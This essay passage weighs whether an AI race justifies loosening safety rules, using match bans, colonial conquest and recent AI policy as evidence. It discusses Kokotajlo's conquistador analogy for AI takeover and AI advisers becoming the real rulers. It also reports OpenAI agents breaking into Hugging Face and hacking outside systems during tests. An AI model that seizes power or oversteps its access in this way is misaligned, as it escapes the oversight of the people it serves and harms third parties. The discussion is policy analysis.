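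Its import ban mattered most, because it protected manufacturers in their home markets even from countries that refused to join. Britain's change of mind illustrates this. In 1907 it imported about 10 million gross of boxes of matches (a gross is 144). Of these, 4 million gross were not safety matches, and most of those probably contained white phosphorus. British manufacturers then told the government that they would accept a ban on making white phosphorus matches if it also banned imports, according to Hansard (1908). They also agreed to license their patents on substitutes to one another on reasonable terms, so that the ban would not favour the few firms that held patents.

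Critics in Parliament thought the ban unnecessary. Only five cases had occurred in five years, all in one of the ten British factories that used white phosphorus. The critics also feared that shutting out imports would let manufacturers form a cartel and raise prices. In Hansard's *White phosphorus matches prohibition bill*, the home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, replied that only continual watchfulness had kept the number of cases so low. The government had tried to write stricter safety regulations after 1906, but found they would impose serious costs on the trade. A complete ban was simpler, and Britain joined the convention in December 1908.

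The ban then spread slowly. The United States never joined the treaty, but in 1912 it introduced a tax that made white phosphorus matches unprofitable. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reports that 13 more countries joined after an international labour conference recommended the treaty in 1919. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, Sweden joined in 1920, Japan in 1921, Belgium in 1922 and China in 1923.

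A company from one of the holdouts did win much of the market. In the 1920s a Swedish match company bought most of the surviving factories around Frutigen and closed them. But Sweden's strength was in safety matches, which had begun to replace phosphorus matches there even before the ban on domestic sales in 1901. Manufacturers could also make strike-anywhere matches with phosphorus sesquisulphide instead. Giving up white phosphorus therefore cost a manufacturer some money but did not force it out of the trade.

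### Where the comparison with AI is weak

All this took decades. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, and China joined the convention 51 years later. Records in AI now last weeks, so a treaty that spread at that pace would come far too late to affect a race. Imitation is also faster, which makes a lead harder to keep. Arkwright's water frame took 21 years to get from patent to a working American mill, while DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months.

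Latecomers to industrialisation also had time to catch up, although many of the peoples whom industrial powers conquered did not. Frey describes how continental Europe built institutions in the late 19th century to absorb British technology, with close cooperation between businesses, banks and governments. In Britain, better machine tools made better machines, but this feedback loop was slow enough for Belgians to buy the tools and start competing workshops. If AI research accelerated so much that a few months' lead became insurmountable, followers would not have that chance.

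Restrictions on matches were easier to enforce than restrictions on AI would be. A chemist could test a match from a shop for the banned ingredient, but an inspector could not tell from a finished AI model whether its developer had skipped a safety test.

The dangers of industrialisation were also mostly local. When Switzerland banned white phosphorus matches, its workers got the full benefit regardless of what Swedish or Japanese factories did. In Gan's model of three AI labs, by contrast, a lab that slows down alone can still be harmed by a catastrophe at either of the other two. The match ban is therefore a better guide to AI harms that stay within one country, such as those from faulty medical software, than to accidents that cross borders.

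## What does colonial expansion show about a large technological lead?

Countries that copied British machines late could still become industrial powers, but much of the world lost its independence before it could industrialize. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) reports in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that by 1914 Europeans ruled, or had once ruled, 84% of the world's land.

Supporters of racing can argue from this history that societies without the most advanced weapons fell to those that had them, so a state that lets safety rules slow it down risks the same fate. Howard also cites this kind of history, but as a reason to give everyone the technology. The history supports racing only if technology explains the conquests and the losers lacked it because they held back from developing it.

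### Hoffman's tournament

Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely started in Britain, so industrialisation cannot explain how the conquests began. Hoffman attributes them to what he calls the gunpowder technology, which includes armed ships, fortresses, drill and supply as well as guns. Gunpowder weapons came from China, and Chinese soldiers were firing in rotating ranks about two centuries before Europeans did. The puzzle is why Europeans then improved the technology faster than anyone else.

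Hoffman argues that European rulers were competing in a tournament, a contest in which people make enormous efforts for a chance at a prize. The prize could be land, money, glory or the defence of a faith, and the rulers' subjects bore most of the cost. His working paper *Why was it Europeans who conquered the world?* (2012) calls it a "winner take all tournament". In the 1780s France spent over 7% of its output on war and Britain 12%, well over twice what China did. At the end of the Cold War, the United States spent 5%.

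In the basic model, two rulers each decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. Fighting has a fixed cost, b, for setting up an army and a tax system. The rulers then raise resources z₁ and z₂, and the first ruler wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). Each unit of resources also has a political cost, c₁ or c₂, which is higher for a ruler who has trouble collecting taxes. If c₂ is higher than c₁, both rulers fight only if P is at least b(1 + c₂/c₁)², and together they raise P/(c₁ + c₂).

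Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10, and both political costs are 1. The prize exceeds the threshold of 40, so both rulers fight, and each raises 25. If the second ruler's political cost rises to 3, the threshold rises to 160, so that ruler stays out and the first takes the prize without fighting. Close rivalry therefore leads to fighting, much as it leads developers to cut precautions in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

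Spending on war improves weapons because rulers can try new ones and learn from their mistakes. If the two rulers spend a total of Z, the best improvement they can expect is aZ/(Z + 1), where a is the largest improvement that existing knowledge allows. The first unit of spending achieves half of that maximum, and the tenth adds less than 1% of it. Scientific progress raises a, so Hoffman expects military innovation to have sped up after the Enlightenment.

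Frequent war was not enough to produce a lead in weapons. Indian states fought constantly and were quick to adopt new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says that rulers also had to spend huge sums and be able to copy one another's advances, and that copying was easier for small countries close together.

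This copying matters for the comparison with AI because European rulers, who raced against one another, gained a lasting lead only over people outside the race. No European state conquered the rest of the continent for long. The people Europeans conquered elsewhere had fallen behind because most had never had the technology or had weaker reasons to spend so much on improving it, not because they had obeyed safety rules.

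The race did not always benefit the racers either. According to Hoffman, fighting on land could cut farm productivity by 25% for up to a generation. From 1880 to 1912, the British Empire made no profit overall and moved income from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes. Even so, he told Caltech that a country with hostile rivals should keep improving its military technology. He added that rivals can avoid much of the fighting if they want something they can divide, such as money or land.

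European rulers fought one another less after 1815, but they kept arming. Military spending by the great powers rose about 1.7% a year from 1816 to 1913, more than a fivefold increase, and research partly replaced learning in battle. Europe's lead over other regions therefore grew fastest during a century of relative peace at home.

### Steamboats, quinine and rapid-fire guns

In his 1981 book *The Tools of Empire*, the historian Daniel Headrick described how steamboats carried European soldiers and cannon up rivers, quinine protected the soldiers from malaria, and rapid-fire guns let a few soldiers defeat many. Disease had previously kept most Europeans out of the African interior. According to figures Hoffman takes from Headrick, 97% of British troops in West Africa between 1823 and 1836 died or had to leave the army. By 1909–1913, after several medical advances, the death rate was under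 1%.

The Battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan on 2 September 1898, is the most famous example of such a one-sided fight. About 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops faced roughly 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan. The invaders had 44 Maxim machine guns and 80 cannon, including those on their ten steamers. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, 10,000 Mahdists died, while the Anglo-Egyptian army had 48 dead and 434 wounded. Even Egyptian units with obsolete rifles stopped attacks at 500 yards, far beyond the range of the best-armed Mahdists.

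Omdurman is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a battle, and in this case the Mahdist state fell with its army. But more than two-thirds of the winning army came from Egypt and Sudan. Britain didn't need a large army of its own because it could arm and command soldiers from other countries.

Defenders with modern weapons sometimes still lost. In 1893 Cecil Rhodes's company used 700 Europeans with machine guns to defeat 5,000 Ndebele warriors armed with rifles in what is now Zimbabwe. A lead of one generation in weapons was enough there, but a larger lead failed elsewhere. The Zulus defeated a British force at Isandlwana in 1879, and Britain eventually gave up trying to conquer Afghanistan, where it struggled to supply its troops and its tactics didn't suit the mountains.

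Headrick himself later stressed these limits in his second book on the subject, *Power over Peoples*. According to the description from its publisher, Princeton University Press, a technology works only in a particular environment, and defenders may respond in unexpected ways. A reviewer in the history journal Connections wrote that the book seems to undermine Headrick's earlier thesis, but judged the two complementary.

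### How a few hundred men conquered empires

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century are harder to explain, because the invaders had neither machine guns nor steamboats. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that the conquistadors won with a tiny share of the world's resources and a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. He used their victories to challenge the common assumption that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined.

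Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men, ambushed the emperor's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized enough ports for Portugal to control much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

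Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox and other illnesses killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity to them, and disrupted their governments and armies. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and been driven from their capital, and that it killed his allies too. Disease also couldn't explain Afonso's success, since people around the Indian Ocean had the same immunity as Europeans.

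Hoffman largely agrees. Enough Aztec warriors survived the epidemic to hold out through a three-month siege. He also cites the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro and thinks their population would have recovered from disease alone. The conquest prevented a recovery because the Spanish forced men to work away from home and took women into their own households. But an epidemic can weaken a state beyond reducing its population, especially when it kills commanders or a ruler, as it did in Tenochtitlan.

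Historians also disagree about how large the technological lead was. Bret Devereaux, a military historian, argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2021) that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. He thinks any one of horses, steel, ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough, and that a Roman legion could also have won if it had been able to cross the ocean. If he is right, the conquests in the Americas show what an enormous lead can do but are weak evidence about a moderate one. Afonso is then the better example for Kokotajlo's argument, but he captured ports, and Devereaux thinks Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in those waters.

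Local allies did the most to make up for the small number of Europeans. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies. The allies fought, carried supplies and hauled the parts of 13 small warships some fifty miles over rough country. Hoffman thinks these alliances are themselves evidence of the power of Spanish technology. The allies could not defeat the Aztecs alone, and they joined Cortés because his weapons could open gaps in the Aztec lines for them to exploit.

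In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a mostly diplomatic process. A conqueror starts small, wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. This weakens the reassuring argument that followers in an AI race could always combine against the leader, because some might prefer to join it.

Three successes are a small sample, however. Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen failed expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro also had the advantage of surprise, whereas governments today know far more about their rivals than the Incas knew about Spain.

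### The Brussels Act and Ethiopia's victory

Once Europeans had better weapons, they tried to keep them from the people they were conquering. The Brussels Conference Act of 1890, a treaty against the slave trade, restricted imports of firearms and ammunition into the part of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. The signatories could still arm their own forces there and let traders sell old-fashioned flintlocks. Slave raiders did depend on guns, but the treaty also made it harder for African states to resist conquest. The treaty resembles today's export controls on chips more than a safety rule, because the countries in the lead exempted themselves.

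European armies were replacing their rifles with newer models in these years, so dealers had plenty of cheap used rifles to sell. Enforcement could be brutal, as when an officer of the Congo Free State hanged Charles Stokes, an Irish trader, in 1895 for selling guns to its enemies. But the signatories were also rivals, and French traders supplied Ethiopia through the port of Djibouti. Italy, which claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate, had brought it into the Brussels agreement. This gave the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, a legal basis for buying arms. Italy had also supplied him with thousands of rifles before they fell out.

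On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, Menelik's army of about 100,000, most of them with firearms, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. The Ethiopians won partly because they had far more men and the Italian columns lost contact with one another, but their imported rifles also removed most of the advantage that let small European forces win elsewhere.

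The restrictions worked better where a state had fewer suppliers. Samori Touré, who ruled an empire in West Africa, bought modern rifles through British Sierra Leone until the British cut off the trade. His blacksmiths learned to copy French repeating rifles, but they made them by hand, too slowly to replace the imports. France captured him in 1898. Ethiopia and Samori's empire faced the same treaty, and the main difference was that a rival power wanted to sell to Ethiopia.

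Adwa is a warning that controls on AI may fail when suppliers compete, because each may see a reason to supply a follower. But followers who depend on imports can also lose them suddenly, as Chinese developers have found with rented chips.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan seems to be a purer case of a country that restricted a decisive technology and was later harmed by doing so. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within decades Japanese gunsmiths were making them in large numbers. Japanese soldiers may have used rotating volleys in the 1570s, about twenty years before Europeans did. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early 17th century, it licensed gunmakers and limited what they could sell. It also expelled most Europeans but allowed the Dutch a small trading post at Nagasaki.

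Noel Perrin made the episode famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. He thought the samurai, the warrior class, had turned against a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. He presented Japan as proof that a country can give up a dangerous technology. Historians have since questioned much of this. Guns did not disappear, and the lords kept stocks of them. David Howell, a historian of Japan, found that farmers also owned many, mainly to drive boar and deer from their crops.

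Hoffman's model suggests a simpler reason Japanese guns stopped improving. When one ruler is far stronger than any challenger, nobody fights for the prize, so rulers have little reason to spend on weapons and little chance to learn from using them. Peace under a single government may therefore have mattered more than any rule about guns.

Either way, the arrangement lasted more than two centuries because Japan was isolated and no foreign power seriously tried to break it. When the United States sent warships to demand trade in 1853, Japan could not resist. The samurai lost their position within a generation. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) notes that the most skilled swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

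Yet nobody colonised Japan. It borrowed foreign technology and military methods so quickly that by 1914, according to Hoffman, it was the only non-European power besides the United States that would dare stand up to European forces. Falling two centuries behind led to unequal treaties and social upheaval, but Japan still had time to recover.

### Carvalho's devastation without a war

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, compares AI with colonialism in a different way. He asks what happens when a society's skills, institutions and sense of purpose stop working, leaving aside killer robots and invading armies. He considers the cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent. The outcome he describes is a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but catastrophic.

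In his scenario, governments under pressure from foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary laws so they can grow faster. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI.

Next, the people who control AI stop needing everyone else. Governments and employers have always depended on workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to pay for schools and share power. If machines can do this work, that reason disappears, and Carvalho expects elites to start undoing the reforms of the 20th century. Finally, people who cannot compete with AI invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to imitate, so human ability declines as AI improves. Output could then fall despite the better technology.

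A country could win the AI race and still have most of its own people end up like a colonised population, which reverses the usual lesson of colonial history. The process would begin with an exemption from the rules, granted to help the country win.

One weakness of the precedent is that colonised societies rarely lost their culture through competition with better technology alone. They also lost land, and often people, to force. In Hoffman's account of Spanish America, forced labour broke up families and kept the population from recovering. It is therefore hard to tell how much damage new technology would have done if the Europeans had only traded. Carvalho's remedies, competition policy and changes to political institutions, rely on a society's ability to defend itself by law, which most colonised peoples lacked.

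### Deterrence, copying and disobedience

Colonial history has no example of a technologically superior state overcoming a threat to its own cities, because none of the states that Europeans conquered could threaten London, Paris or Madrid. At Omdurman Britain risked an army, and it could have sent another. A state that attacked a nuclear power today would risk its own cities, even if it had much better AI.

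AI knowledge also spreads far faster than gunpowder technology did outside Europe. But Hoffman's account suggests that copying protects some followers more than others. European rulers could imitate one another because they had similar armies and tax systems, whereas many rulers elsewhere could not raise enough money or reorganise their states. By the First World War, most of the great powers had armies of nearly five million soldiers or more, over 25 times the 18th-century average, and few newcomers could afford to compete. China, which has its own developers and a large stock of chips, resembles a European rival. A country with no large data centres is more like the states outside the tournament, so the colonial comparison fits it better.

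The last difference is that an advanced AI, unlike a cannon, might pursue goals that its owner never chose. Cortés is a partial parallel, because his expedition was illegal. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. Spain still gained an empire because Cortés conquered in its name, but an AI that escaped control might have no such loyalty to its owner.

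Kokotajlo was more interested in AI as the conqueror than in any country that owned it. He imagined a conflict in which the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. His account of Mexico includes a closer precedent for that scenario than Spain's victory. The people of Tlaxcala allied with Cortés to defeat their old enemies, the Aztecs, but the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the conquests prove nothing about AI, though he stood by his conclusions after reading several histories.

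## Has competition already weakened AI rules?

If the winner-takes-all argument is right, developers and governments will loosen their rules when they fear losing to someone less careful. The recent record is a better test of this than colonial history, because the societies that Europeans conquered had not held back for the sake of safety. Since 2025, several companies and governments have loosened AI rules, and most of them mentioned competition. But anyone who dislikes a rule has a reason to blame a rival for its removal, so it is more useful to ask whether the rule would have survived without the rival.

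### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and which safeguards they need. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to make it only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

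OpenAI's clause is clearly a response to competition, since it would have no use without rivals. But it only permits OpenAI to loosen its rules later. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, nobody could invoke it, because somebody would first have to release a model without safeguards. However, the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little to the danger and a third even less. Each company could therefore satisfy the condition in turn.

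### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's change of policy fits the argument more closely. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that leaves out the pledge to pause.

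Williams and Freund describe the company's main reason as a collective action problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. If the race argument is right, a careful developer will give almost exactly this reason.

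Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The old policy had worked fairly well when its goals were within reach, for instance by getting many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But people generally understood its next levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. The policy also distorted the company's risk assessments. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because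 doing so could trigger very burdensome measures.

Most of these flaws stem from competition. A long pause is much easier to accept if rivals pause too, and Karnofsky concedes that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do so. But one of his reasons would apply even without rivals. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this state of uncertainty, when a pause would mostly look like a false alarm. Competition was therefore probably the main cause of the change, but not the only one.

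The pledge had also been weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says they were never meant to make responsible companies slow down alone. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to do so.

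Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals didn't match them. Its new policy promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer waited for the others in this way, none would strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. It also kept its existing protections and now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports include models it uses only internally when they pose significant extra risks.

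Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. This supports Anthropic's claim that acting alone is inefficient, but a quarter of a large reduction in risk is still worth having.

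### Washington's race against the states

The American government began loosening its rules before either company did. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, treated winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

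The AI race looks more like a justification for Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order than a cause of it. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, in a passage that complained that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" but didn't mention China. Washington became alarmed about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 only after Trump had revoked the order.

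The campaign against state laws relied more heavily on the race as an argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records that the administration then proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted it by the summer.

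A company that must follow dozens of different laws has a fair complaint, but it would have that complaint even if China had no AI industry. A single federal law as strict as California's would also remove the inconsistency. The race can explain why the administration wanted to act quickly, but not why it preferred weaker rules to uniform ones.

By June 2026 the same administration was adding some oversight, through an executive order and a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. Advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published the framework. Fear of falling behind has loosened rules that might slow American developers, but it has also produced new restrictions meant to slow their rivals, including the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

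### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices from August 2027. In July 2025, after companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral had asked for a two-year delay, a spokesman for the European Commission ruled out any pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying most of the duties until as late as December 2027, and those for products until as late as August 2028.

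The Commission's immediate reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was expected of them. But the Commission had also made competitiveness a central aim after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in 2024 that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. It put the delay in a package meant to reduce burdens on business, rather than postponing the rules briefly and resisting other changes, so competition was at least one cause.

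The delay mainly concerns uses of AI, so it has little to do with who reaches the frontier. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, including extra safety duties for the most capable models, began on schedule in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, but Meta refused.

### The call to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

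In the race models, a company can gain from a limit on everyone even if it would lose by slowing down alone, so the people leading a race may have reason to ask for it to slow down. Meanwhile the companies kept racing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September, the day their leaders met Trump, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, and a leaked Anthropic prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

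On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This is unusually direct evidence of haste weakening a safeguard. It doesn't show how much of the haste was due to competition, but OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry without rivals.

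The politicians gave different reasons for not legislating. Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and told reporters that frontier models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Johnson's reason doesn't depend on a foreign rival, because when AI changes faster than legislators can agree on a bill, rules fall behind even if nobody wants to weaken them.

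Some Chinese commentators saw the call for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Anthropic was also asking for tighter export controls and wanted the United States to extend its lead, which made the suspicion easier to believe. Whatever the leader's motives, a slowdown that preserved the current ranking would benefit it more than those behind it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

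The meeting on 29 September produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four layers of controls and audits.

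The accord included no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on the first dates with the government in early December.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
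| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers training as well as release, but each company sets its own minimum standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls were designed to do very little.

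The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). In October, however, the government's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that wants government contracts or export licences may take that warning seriously even without a fine.

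The accord also does not limit the speed of AI development, although the leaders of several signatories had asked for a slowdown weeks before. It is hard to say whether competition kept a limit out, because Trump feared losing the race but also disliked regulation. He treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and he opposed new safety rules anyway. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and proposed legislation in November. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

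Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. If he is right, a law requiring the same four layers would not set the United States back in the race, and the main argument for keeping them voluntary fails. If safety does slow innovation, a voluntary accord puts the most careful signatory at a disadvantage. A better argument for starting with voluntary measures is that nobody yet knows which controls work, so a law might lock in the wrong ones. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, calls this route to self-regulation a positive step in many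 ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

The accord is a gain over the federal rules that existed the day before, because it added promises and removed no duties. But some competitors didn't sign it, including Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese company.

### Rules adopted in spite of the race

California's passage of SB 53 shows that competition does not always defeat regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year before the accord. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

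New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Hochul had negotiated with the legislature for a milder version that lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies had lobbied hard against the original bill, so the act is evidence that a state can regulate AI during a race, but also that the industry can weaken the rules.

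These laws also show that voluntary rules can have lasting effects. Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for frontier models. One of Karnofsky's original goals was for such frameworks to be a testbed for regulation. But the laws don't stop a company from weakening its commitments. Under SB 53 a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so Anthropic could drop its pause pledge without breaking the law.

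China has kept adding rules too, although its developers are behind and short of chips. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content, and an amendment to its cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. Providers of public chatbots still need to pass a security assessment, like the one that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. The government accepts these delays largely to keep political control over what chatbots tell people. That motive is very different from preventing catastrophic accidents, but the delays show that a state in second place may slow its own companies for something it values enough.

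Most of the American and European rules that have survived require frontier developers to publish, test, report and manage risks, but don't make them wait for a licence before training a model. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected chiefly that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so competition wasn't his main stated reason. Still, the pattern suggests that the race has done more to limit what rules require than to prevent them altogether.

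Voters may now push in the other direction. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a campaign that wants countries to agree to slow AI down. The following month, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But AI seems to have decided few votes outside local races, and any law would still need Trump's signature.

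### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has argued since 2023 that talk of a race with China serves companies that want less regulation. It says these companies present themselves as national assets, so that any attempt to limit their power looks like helping China. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* adds that the same story helps them obtain government support for data centres and energy. Abiri makes a related point about the belief that safety must give way to speed, but AI Now focuses more on who benefits from that belief.

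There is good evidence that companies cite competition with China to oppose regulation. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It also warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. Granting what OpenAI wanted would have saved it money whether or not China was close behind.

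OpenAI later changed its position. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. It may have wanted one manageable set of rules before Congress wrote a harsher one. But a company that wanted no regulation would not have proposed making California's rules national, so AI Now's account doesn't explain everything companies do.

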